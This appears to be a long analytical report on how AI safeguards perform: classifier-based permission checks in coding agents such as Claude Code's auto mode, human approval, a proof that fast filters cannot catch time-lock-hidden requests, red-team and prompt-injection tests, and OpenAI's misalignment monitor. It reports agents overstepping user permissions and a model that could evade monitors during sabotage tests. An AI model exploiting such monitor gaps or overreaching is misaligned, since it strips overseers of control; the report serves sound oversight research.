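Engineers encountered the same problem long before language models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write and test software, describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson had programmers write separate versions of the same program. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. In a newer study of 12 AI models by Nogueira and colleagues, majority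 votes among five AI-written versions gained less than half of the reliability that would have been possible with independent failures.

Hard cases can produce this pattern even when the layers have nothing else in common. In Yang's data, difficulty accounted for 32% to 62% of the judges' excess shared misses, depending on how Yang measured it. A shared physical cause can also produce the pattern. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the safety of underground experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, distinguishes redundancy from functional independence. Functional independence requires that one barrier's failure doesn't make another's much more likely. In the paper's example, sensors can detect a cooling fault through flow, pressure or temperature before a separate safety system cuts the power. This kind of diversity supports independence but doesn't guarantee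 it.

The same test applies to the people in charge of a stack. An executive who can loosen every threshold at once is a common cause of failure, even if the classifiers are very different. Ten technically independent layers under one person's authority may together give strong protection against accidents but none against a bad decision by that person.

### What a weaker filter can't detect

All these calculations assume that testing can measure a filter's miss rate and better engineering can lower it. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models there is a limit. They consider a powerful model that nobody fully trusts and a filter that reads each prompt before the model does. The filter's designers can question the model and study its answers, but they can't look inside it. The filter must also run significantly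 faster than the model and let ordinary prompts through. These conditions are realistic, since a filter as large as the model would be slow and expensive.

Ball and colleagues prove that for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a model, and a set of prompts that make it produce harmful output, such that no filter significantly faster than the model can tell those prompts from the harmless ones. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles seal a message quickly, but opening it takes a fixed, much larger amount of computation, which extra machines working in parallel can't speed up. The model has enough computing time to recover a request hidden this way, but the faster filter can't detect that the prompt contains one.

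A filter that can't tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones blocks about the same share of both. If it blocks 0.5% of the harmless prompts, it will catch about 0.5% of these harmful ones, and to catch 80% it would have to block about 80% of the harmless ones. Changing the threshold therefore doesn't help. Stacking more fast filters doesn't help either, because the stack is itself a filter, and the theorem applies to it as long as its total running time stays well below the model's.

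Ball and colleagues have a related result for filters that read the model's answers. For some models and kinds of harm, no efficient filter can separate harmful answers from harmless ones, even if it has more computing power than the model. This applies when the harm appears only once someone uses the answer. Their example is a complicated business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a firm away from certain kinds of client.

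The theorem proves only that such models exist. Ball and colleagues accept that their constructed model may behave in a contrived way. They reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them, and that an outside body which can't inspect a model needs a filter that works whatever is inside. The proof shows that nobody can guarantee that an outside filter that uses little compute will work for every possible model. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes further and presents the result as true of any filter-based system. The proof doesn't give a miss rate for any filter now in use.

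It also assumes that time-lock puzzles work, which researchers have good reasons to believe but nobody has proved. Such beliefs can be wrong. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, explains that the new algorithm doesn't extend to all the problems in the same broad class, so it is not a general attack on cryptography.

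The theorem still allows for several kinds of safeguard. A fast filter can still stop ordinary misuse, as the one in the example does. A slower check might find a hidden request after the model has answered, but that may be too late to prevent harm. Classifiers that read a model's activations, such as those OpenAI uses for some high-risk topics, fall outside the proof's conditions because they can draw on work the model has already done. A later version of the paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), concludes that reliable filtering needs computing resources comparable to the model's own and access to its internals.

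Control therefore also lies partly with whoever sets the safety budget, because the amount of computation a filter gets limits what it can detect. The 2025 paper points out that if the filter is as powerful as the model, someone also has to make sure the filter is safe. A government auditor who can only send a model questions and read its answers can't rule out hidden behaviour of this kind, so Ball and colleagues argue that auditors should have access to the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves.

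## Experiments that compare human approval with an automated check

When Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, a classifier took over from people in deciding which actions to block. Several groups have measured how well people and the classifier do this. The classifier is good at recognising dangerous commands but much worse at working out whether the user has allowed them, so results that seem to conflict can both be right. In the largest study, the classifier stopped about eight in nine dangerous commands, while people stopped about one in seven. In a test by outside researchers, auto mode let four out of five unauthorised actions through.

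### How auto mode reaches a decision

In the design Anthropic published in March 2026, auto mode sorts every action the agent proposes into one of three tiers. The first covers specific actions the user has approved in advance and tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files. The second covers edits to files inside the project folder. Actions in these two tiers go ahead without a check. Anthropic exempts the edits because programmers usually keep older versions of their files and can review the changes later. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests, and tasks the agent hands to other agents.

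Anthropic therefore decides most of what the classifier checks, but users affect it too. They can give Claude Code standing permission to run whole classes of commands, and some of these permissions are so broad that almost anything could skip the classifier. Auto mode suspends the broad permissions while it is on, though Anthropic concedes that its list of them will never be complete.

The classifier is a language model that works in two stages. The first stage answers only yes or no and has instructions to block when in doubt. If it finds no problem, the action runs at once. If it would block the action, a second stage reasons through the same material and gives the final answer. Reasoning takes time and money, so the classifier uses it only for the few actions that the first stage flags.

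Both stages read the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its commands. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't use them to get an action approved, and the output because it may contain an attacker's instructions. As a result, the classifier lacks some facts. If a user asks Claude to cancel a job and Claude cancels job abc123, nothing the classifier reads shows whether Claude found that ID in a list or made it up. Anthropic also tried a fuller version, which did worse on overreaching actions, and a version with only the actions, which missed the fewest but blocked things users had plainly asked for. By August, Anthropic was giving the classifier a few extra facts, such as whether the destination of an upload is public.

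More than twenty default rules cover actions like mass deletion, disabling security logs and changing jobs that the agent didn't create. Anything the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Both users and Anthropic can edit the rules. *Choose a permission mode*, part of Anthropic's documentation for the product, records how the defaults change between versions. Versions before 2.1.203 blocked every direct upload of code to a project's main branch, while versions from 2.1.211 on allow it unless the content breaks another rule. The same command could therefore be blocked before an update and allowed after it. Anthropic can also switch auto mode off from its own servers, and an employer can disable it for its staff.

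When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route rather than work around the refusal. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the session returns to manual approval, or the program stops if no user is present. This limits the agent's chances to get past the classifier by retrying. A few actions, such as sending secrets to an outside destination, never get the classifier's approval. A user who wants to do one of these anyway must deliberately override the block by leaving auto mode or running the command personally.

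### Error rates at each stage

Anthropic tested the two stages on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

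Of 10,000 ordinary actions, the first stage would stop 850, and the second would release 810 of them. Of 100 overreaching actions, the first stage would stop about 93, and the second would release about ten of them. Anthropic could have caught those ten by shipping the first stage alone. It judged that sparing users hundreds of needless interruptions mattered more, which is the same kind of decision as setting a threshold.

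The 17% miss rate comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the set contains no overreach that everyone failed to notice.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but treated something the user said as consent. For example, a user might ask Claude to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier would treat this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm. It wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action by hand.

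### The study of 1,053 testers

For its August 2026 study of whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. The classifier judged the same commands.

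The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89.0%). Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that the classifier had allowed. By subtraction, both blocked 137 commands and neither blocked 110.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
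| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If a person and the classifier had both reviewed every command and either could block it, they would have blocked 943. Adding the classifier to human review would have raised the block rate from 13.6% to 89.6%, but adding human review to the classifier would have raised it only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. If their misses had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught 13.6% of those commands, or about 16, and the combined rate would have been slightly higher, at 90.5%. Testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, a gap that chance would rarely produce. Some dangerous commands are apparently hard for both testers and the classifier to recognize. More alert testers wouldn't have changed the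 combined rate much either. If they had caught 17%, with independent misses, they would have stopped about 20 of the 116 and brought the combined rate to 90.9%.

That 17% is roughly what testers achieved early in a session. Testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts stopped about 5% of the dangerous commands, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester met only one dangerous command, so the two figures compare different people. Growing inattention is the obvious explanation for the drop, and it fits Aghion and Tirole's overloaded superior, who takes a cursory look and approves, but the testers who got through that many prompts may also have been the quickest to click. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written code and found that their approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4% with experience. They also took longer over their reviews,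 so the rise doesn't by itself prove that they had become careless.

In manual mode, a person has the formal authority to refuse any command, but in this study that authority gave them very little effective control. The study has several limits, and most of them favour the classifier. Anthropic sells the product and published the result to explain why it was changing the default. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had none of their own work at risk and didn't know, as a developer would, which files matter and whose they are. The planted commands were obviously dangerous, which suits a classifier with a list of dangerous things. A classifier that blocked every command would also have scored 100%, and Anthropic gave no false positive rate for these sessions.

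The study also compares the classifier with the average tester rather than a careful reviewer. In March, Anthropic aimed auto mode mainly at people who would otherwise skip all checks. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan have started in auto mode by default since version 2.1.283. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

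### People with fewer and plainer prompts

People did much better in the experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. One group had to approve or block each action, and blocked 59.6% of the overreach.

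A second group had help from a model that could allow an action or refer it to the user. The model referred all seven overreaching actions and three of the 11 that the task required. But the participants stopped only 53.9% of the overreach, which is no better than without the model. They approved the other 46%, and the model had no power to block it. With that power, the model would have stopped all the overreach, along with three actions that the user needed.

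A third group wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until a prompt appeared, so their authority to set rules did little to help them. The group blocked only about 40% of the overreach, and participants had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead.

Participants may have wanted some of what they approved. In the first group, 88% agreed to an unrequested call to the airport, but only 21% agreed to a public post announcing that the user was travelling. A lounge pass also matters much less than a destroyed database, so the 60% and 13.6% figures don't measure the same skill.

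The form of the prompt may explain part of the gap. Yan's participants saw at most 18 actions, each described in plain language, including the recipient, the data or the amount of money. Programmers usually see a command instead. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports and found 31 in which the approval prompt didn't show what the command would do to users' files. Even an attentive person can't make an informed decision from such a prompt.

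### A stress test with ambiguous requests

The classifier itself is weak at catching routine commands that are dangerous because of their target. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in April 2026 on 128 requests to clean up code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services and delete stored files. The requests ranged from exact instructions to remarks that some old jobs "could use attention". In each case, the environment also contained similar items that the agent was supposed to leave alone, such as a colleague's job with almost the same name.

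The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 affected at least one item outside the permitted set, and auto mode let 115 of them through, a miss rate of 81.0%. Auto mode also blocked 22 of the 111 permitted actions. Ji and colleagues used a language model to label the actions. A human checker agreed with the model on 44 of 50 actions, and reversing the six disputed labels would barely change the result.

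Auto mode did not send 93 of the 253 actions (36.8%) to the classifier because they were file edits inside the project folder. Version control makes such edits easy to undo in ordinary programming, but here some of the files themselves recorded the state of the jobs and stored data. Fifty-one of the unchecked edits were unauthorised, and all 51 went ahead. The agent used a convenient tool that happened to fall outside the check, without trying to evade it.

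Poor coverage explains only about 11 of the 64 percentage points between the 81% miss rate and Anthropic's 17%. Among the 160 actions the classifier checked, it missed 64 of the 91 unauthorised ones, or 70.3%. If it had also checked the file edits and missed the same share of unauthorised ones, its overall miss rate would have been 70.3% instead of 81%.

The classifier blocked 30% of the unauthorised actions it checked and 32% of the authorised ones, so on these tasks its verdicts were almost unrelated to whether the user had given permission. It blocked more actions of both kinds when the request concerned live systems. Across all the agent's actions, the false positive rate rose from 9.2% in low-risk settings to 34.8% in high-risk ones, while the miss rate fell only from 88.1% to 74.7%. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode on, compared with 29.7% with no checks.

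### Rules that nobody had stated

Ji and colleagues' benchmark deliberately places permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so they don't claim that their result refutes the 17%. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of three products. Claude Code's checker missed 54% of the unauthorised actions it received, OpenAI's Codex missed 93% and Alibaba's Qwen Code missed 80%. None of the three checkers blocked unauthorised actions significantly more often than authorised ones.

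The three agents took 143 unauthorised actions in total. Of these, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For instance, one user asked an agent to delete old files from a range of tickets, without saying that it should delete only the user's own files. The benchmark's answer key contained that limit, but the checker had no access to it.

Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request saying whose items the agent could change and in which part of the system, and reran the checkers on the same actions. Claude Code's miss rate fell from 67% to 8%, and its false positive rate from 42% to 2%. (The 67% differs from the earlier 54% because the checker's verdicts vary between runs and there were only 24 unauthorised actions.) The other two products improved by similar amounts. When the agents repeated the tasks with the extra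 sentence, they proposed no unauthorised actions in 384 runs, so there were none for the checkers to veto.

| Dangerous or unauthorised actions | Missed | Harmless or authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 52 real overreaching actions, March | 17% | 0.4% |
| 1,053 planted commands, August | 11% | not reported |
| 142 actions after ambiguous requests, April | 81% | 20% |
| 91 of those that reached the classifier | 70% | 32% |
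| 24 actions on a newer version, limits unstated | 67% | 42% |
| The same 24 actions, limits stated | 8% | 2% |

The benchmark alone does not explain the 81%. Deleting a colleague's files harms them even if nobody had written down the limit, and the classifier's own rules treat whatever the agent picks by itself as unauthorised. Anthropic's March description includes nearly this case. A user says "cancel my job", the agent chooses the job with the closest name, and the classifier is supposed to block the action because the job could belong to someone else. A classifier that followed this rule would have blocked many of the actions that were missed, but it would also have stopped the agent whenever it guessed correctly.

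The sentence that worked so well came from the answer key, so it was always complete and correct. Real users would have to write and update such limits themselves, and Yan's participants mostly postponed that kind of decision.

When the checking model was replaced with a more capable one from the same company, misses rose slightly for both Codex and Qwen Code. Claude Code's misses fell from ten to one, but Yang and colleagues found that the stronger model had declined to answer in all 197 cases that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

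A checker can also recognise that an action lacks permission and still approve it, as Codex did. In one run with the limits stated, Codex rated 76 of 84 unauthorised actions as poorly authorised. It blocked all 46 that it also rated high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium-risk, usually because the effects looked small or reversible. Because Codex had already detected the missing permission in those 16 cases, whoever decides how the two ratings combine has more control over them than someone improving detection.

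### Attacks by outside testers

Neither the August study nor the ambiguous tasks involved an attacker. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into recordings of real coding sessions. It shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment. Apollo then retested the classifier on attacks that Anthropic had no access to. It caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

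Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. That total includes the attacks Anthropic had worked on, so the result on the unseen set is better evidence of a general improvement. The rates come only from Anthropic. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the methods but gives no rates. It also leaves open the two questions on which the ambiguous requests exposed weaknesses: what it means for a user to authorise an action during a task that runs for days, and how much information a monitor should receive.

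Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But repeated runs of one scenario aren't independent tests, and if only the 72 scenarios count, the true success rate could still be as high as about 4%. Willison (2026), a developer who had predicted a security disaster involving coding agents, welcomed the finding but asked for more independent confirmation.

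Auto mode contributed little to that zero, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even with every permission check turned off. In this test, the model and the people who trained it supplied nearly all the protection. But how much difference a check makes depends heavily on the model behind it. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% in Codex's automatic review mode, a cut of more than two-thirds.

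### Showing the approver what a command does

The approvers discussed so far read a command before it runs. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the text of a command may not reveal its effects. The same command to clean and rebuild a project might delete temporary files in one folder and the original source code in another, because a file that the command calls determines what is deleted. An approver that reads only the command receives the same text in both cases, so no threshold can separate them.

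The Caper system first runs each command in a sealed copy of the working environment. It records which files changed, which secrets the command read and what connections it tried to make, then summarizes this in a short report. A separate language model compares the report with the user's request. If the model approves the command, Caper makes the changes permanent. Otherwise, it restores the earlier state and sends the agent the reason for the refusal.

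Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 682 development tasks with a built-in risk of harm and on 102 tasks in which a program did what the user wanted but also damaged a file that nobody had mentioned. Each of those 102 tasks had a safe counterpart with the same request and command but a harmless program.

| | Harm in the 682 tasks | Harm in the 102 tasks | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
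| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper on its own | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with a different company's model as its classifier and another as the agent, so the figures don't measure the product as Anthropic sells it. The comparison inside Claude Code is still fair because both approvers there used the same models.

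Caper's report of observed effects reduced both harmful approvals and unnecessary blocks, which moving the approver's threshold can't do. Without the report, the same approver allowed harm in 17.6% of the 102 tasks and blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. When a model predicted the effects instead of observing them, harm fell to 3.9%, but the approver still blocked 61.8% of the twins. Observed effects brought that down to 1.0%. The report raised the cost of a task only from 1.7 to 1.9 cents.

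Who receives the evidence also matters. YoloFS, from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, shows the agent a summary of its changes after each command and lets it undo them. In the 102 tasks, the agent undid something in 66 runs, three of which ended in harm. It undid nothing in the other 36 runs, and 33 of those ended in harm. The overall rate of harm was 35.3%, more than four times Caper's, because the decision stayed with the agent that had proposed the command.

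Evidence about effects alone wouldn't have resolved the ambiguous requests. When Yang and colleagues gave checkers the output of earlier commands and the owner of each item, without stating the limits, the average miss rate stayed close to 60%. When the limits were stated, the same information cut the miss rate from 9% to 1%. Knowing that a file belongs to a colleague helps only if the checker also knows that colleagues' files are off limits. Caper's hidden damage was easier to judge, because people who ask for a project to be deployed almost never want its source code erased.

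Caper also depends on undoing what it has tried. It can restore a deleted file, but it can't recall an email or a payment, so Wu and colleagues cut the test environment off from the network. Their benchmarks contain no attacker who adapts to the system, and they tested only automated approvers. Yan's participants, who read plain descriptions of consequences, stopped far more than the testers who read commands, which suggests that a report of effects might help people too. But those experiments differed in so many other ways that we can't estimate the size of the benefit.

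## Usage data from deployed products, and who reviews the blocks

Usage data that Anthropic published in August 2026 show that people who use Claude Code in their daily work approve 97% of its permission prompts, even though, unlike the testers, they have their own files at risk. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Such data don't show whether people were right to use their veto.

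### Prompts, plans and standing permissions

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve commands by reflex. That may be true, but the rate alone doesn't prove it, because if one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would still approve 99.9% of them. Automated reviewers can approve an even larger share than people do. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a mode of OpenAI's Codex in which a separate AI agent answers permission requests in the user's place and approves about 99% of them. A reviewer's effectiveness depends on whether its few refusals include the dangerous commands, and the study of 1,053 testers is much better evidence on that than an approval rate.

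Many users have also reduced the number of prompts they see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow-rule, a standing permission for certain shell commands, and the share was growing by about a percentage point a week. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow anything run through a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as broad. If these are shares of all users, as the wording suggests, almost everyone with an allow-rule lets the agent do nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of the company's own Codex users allowed every command beginning with "python".

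The 97% approval rate therefore covers only the prompts that users still see. Anthropic hasn't published the share of all actions that a person considered before execution, which would show how much the human veto covers. That share must be well below 100%.

The 39% suggests that users still exercise judgment when they are asked a suitable question. Users see a plan before the work starts and can compare it with what they want, whereas a prompt interrupts the work over a single command, and a developer may face dozens or hundreds of prompts in a day. Users who reject a plan can also expect a revised one, so rejection is a way to ask for changes.

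Most of those rejections probably have little to do with safety. A user may find a plan too elaborate, or see that Claude has misunderstood the request. Anthropic doesn't report the reasons, and its tester study planted dangerous commands but no dangerous plans. People who ask for plans may also be more careful than those who don't. But the contrast suggests that users still have a good deal of control over the aim and approach of a task, and much less over the individual steps.

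That could still help with safety. Checkers missed far fewer unauthorised actions when Yang and colleagues stated the limits of a request, and a user who corrects a plan has a chance to state them.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the harm done in the two modes. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data with the company. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. One measured the severity of any harm, with 0 for a fully reversible local change, 7 for damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and 10 for irreversible harm to a whole company. The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

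Among manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained harm of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Auto mode also did better at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

The result is encouraging for auto mode, but it can't prove that auto mode caused the difference. Auto mode was not yet the default, so users chose their mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had safer tasks or better backups. Some may have gone back to manual approval for risky work on live systems, as Anthropic recommends. In that case manual sessions would contain more serious harm even if the two modes were equally good at preventing it.

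Another problem with the sample is that both percentages are shares of flagged sessions. Suppose serious harm is equally common in the two modes and the safety systems flag every harmful session, but they also flag more harmless sessions in auto mode. The invented numbers below reproduce Anthropic's percentages exactly.

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
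| Sessions with serious unrequested harm | 24 | 24 |
| Flagged sessions | 381 | 1,000 |
| Share of flagged sessions with such harm | 6.3% | 2.4% |

Anthropic hasn't published how many sessions it flagged in each mode, so nobody outside the company can rule this out. The bias could also run against auto mode. Auto mode lets Claude work for longer without interruption, and a longer session has more chances to go wrong. Auto mode's advantage could therefore be larger when harm is measured per hour of work instead of per session.

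The grading model may also share the classifier's tendency to read consent into what users say. If so, it would count some unrequested actions as requested and leave them out of the 2.4%. Anthropic did not report any comparison between the model's grades and human ones.

A randomised trial would settle much of this. Anthropic could assign willing users to one mode or the other and count harm in all their sessions, flagged or not. The default changed earlier on some plans than on others, which might provide weaker evidence of the same kind.

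### The change of default

From August 14, 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. Anthropic also stopped charging those customers for the extra text the classifier processes, which removed one reason to turn auto mode off. Enterprise customers and those using Claude through the API or cloud providers still had to opt in, though Anthropic planned to change their default within about a month. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps.

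The effect on a user's control depends on what that user did before. People who had been answering every prompt, and who may have been reviewing carefully, handed the most decisions to the classifier. Someone with a standing permission for Python had already given up most of those decisions. Auto mode suspends such broad rules, so the classifier now checks commands that nobody was checking. Users who had deliberately made "no checks" their default had the least protection, and their setting stayed the same, although some were asked once whether they wanted to switch.

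Users keep formal authority, since they can return to manual approval with a keystroke unless their employer has fixed the mode. But for anyone who stays with the default, Anthropic's rules and thresholds now determine which risky actions run. This also concentrates risk, because a bad change to the default rules could affect everyone in auto mode at once, while a careless user endangers mainly one project.

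OpenAI's documentation for Codex calls auto-review "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the same actions still need approval and only the approver changes. To illustrate the scale, Trębacz and colleagues describe 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 ran inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can act without approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user in manual mode. Auto-review approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and asked the user about the other three.

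The number of decisions left to the user thus fell from 720 to three. The user may give those three more attention than they would have given any of the 720, but they never see the 713 approvals, which would include any danger that auto-review missed. In tests on artificial cases where the agent overstepped its instructions, auto-review refused 90.3%. Trębacz and colleagues caution that testers managed to mislead it and that it would not reliably stop a model strategically hiding its intentions.

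### Astra's monitor from the user's side

OpenAI's monitor for GPT-6 Astra runs alongside the agent, so a person who gets an alarm may have to judge something that has already happened. That person's options depend on the product, as OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* and its developer guide, *Misalignment monitoring*, explain.

| Where Astra is running | What the monitor can do | What the person can do |
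|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT or Codex, where review is available | Pause the conversation | Read the findings and decide whether to continue |
| On mobile, or under a no-storage agreement | End the conversation | Check the work already done |
| Responses API, with a continuous history | Stop the conversation | Check the work, with no general way to resume |
| Responses API, without such a history | Send an alert, if the customer has set this up | Investigate and stop the agent themselves |
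| Chat Completions API | Nothing, because it doesn't run there | Rely on other safeguards |

In ChatGPT and Codex, the user can often overrule the monitor and so make the final decision. OpenAI asks users to compare the monitor's findings with what they wanted and to leave the task stopped if they can't tell whether it is safe. If they continue, the monitor stays on and may pause the task again. In the API, the same alarm can leave the final decision with OpenAI's software. The stop is final for that conversation, perhaps because software often runs there with nobody watching.

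A user reviewing a pause has some advantages over one answering a permission prompt, because the monitor has already flagged the suspicious behaviour and there is an explanation to read. But the user also wants the task finished, and false alarms could teach people to click "continue". OpenAI set the monitor's thresholds conservatively and told users before launch that it would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious link to cybersecurity. It has not published how often the monitor pauses a task, how many pauses are false alarms, or how often users resume, so nobody outside the company can tell whether this review works better than Claude Code's permission prompts, which users approve 97% of the time.

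Stopping a conversation doesn't undo what the agent has already done. In the API, an alert marked "paused" means only that the monitor registered a block, not that the work stopped. Some alerts don't include a reason, and OpenAI warns that the alerts aren't a complete audit history, so a company that wants to investigate needs its own records.

Users can review only what the monitor notices. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating details, which leaves the monitor with less evidence. OpenAI also found that, when told to avoid detection, Astra could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without the company's internal monitors catching it. OpenAI notes that these tests were artificial and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor.

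### Complaints about a single block

Someone whose chat request triggers a classifier usually has nobody to appeal to. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, when a classifier causes a switch from Claude Opus 5 or 5.5 to another model, the user sees a notice, and a label on the answer identifies the model that wrote it. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including web pages, files and its memory of earlier chats, so the user may not have typed the text that caused the switch.

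The user can edit the message and try again, or turn off automatic switching so that the conversation pauses instead. A feedback button lets users report a mistaken block. Anthropic uses these reports to refine the classifiers, but it doesn't promise to rule on individual reports. Security professionals and life-science organisations can apply for programmes that loosen some restrictions, and Anthropic decides who qualifies.

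Anthropic also charges for blocked requests in biology and two other categories, even when the classifier stops them before Claude answers. The charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. Anthropic says it chose these categories because its false positive rates are lowest there, but it doesn't give the rates.

Companies put more organised effort into finding the opposite error, where a safeguard lets a dangerous request through. Bug bounties, for example, pay outsiders to report flaws in safeguards, and those flaws are usually of this kind. Before Astra's launch, OpenAI described a rapid-response team that works around the clock on reported jailbreaks, and it is developing a common severity scale with other companies. OpenAI hasn't published how many reports the team receives or how quickly it fixes the problems. This work can reduce the false negative rate, but it doesn't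 help a researcher whose harmless question a classifier has blocked.

### Bans, appeals and reversals

Bans have a formal appeals process, and Anthropic publishes figures for it. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, almost eight times as many as Anthropic reported for the previous six months. The oldest row in the table comes from the August 2025 edition of that report.

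| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned bans as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The share of successful appeals roughly tripled as bans surged. Anthropic may have become less accurate or more willing to correct mistakes, or it may have started banning a different mix of accounts. Its reasons for banning accounts include misusing the model, breaching its terms of service and signing up from an unsupported country. The totals combine these reasons, so they don't show how many bans were related to dangerous requests.

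The 10.6% figure covers only bans that were appealed, and only 3.5% of banned users appealed. If every ban without an appeal was correct, about 0.4% of all bans were mistakes, or 42,000. If those bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the total would be about 1.2 million. Many banned accounts may belong to spammers who expected to lose them, which would put the true number nearer the lower estimate. Both estimates assume that Anthropic judged the appeals correctly.

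The Safeguards team that designs the detection systems also handles appeals. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, a banned user logs in and fills out a form, and replies have recently taken longer than usual. Automated systems supply much of the evidence for the original ban, and the classifiers among them are versions of Claude, as Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) explains. A team member reviewing an appeal can correct an obvious error, but the team would probably miss a mistake in its understanding of its own rules.

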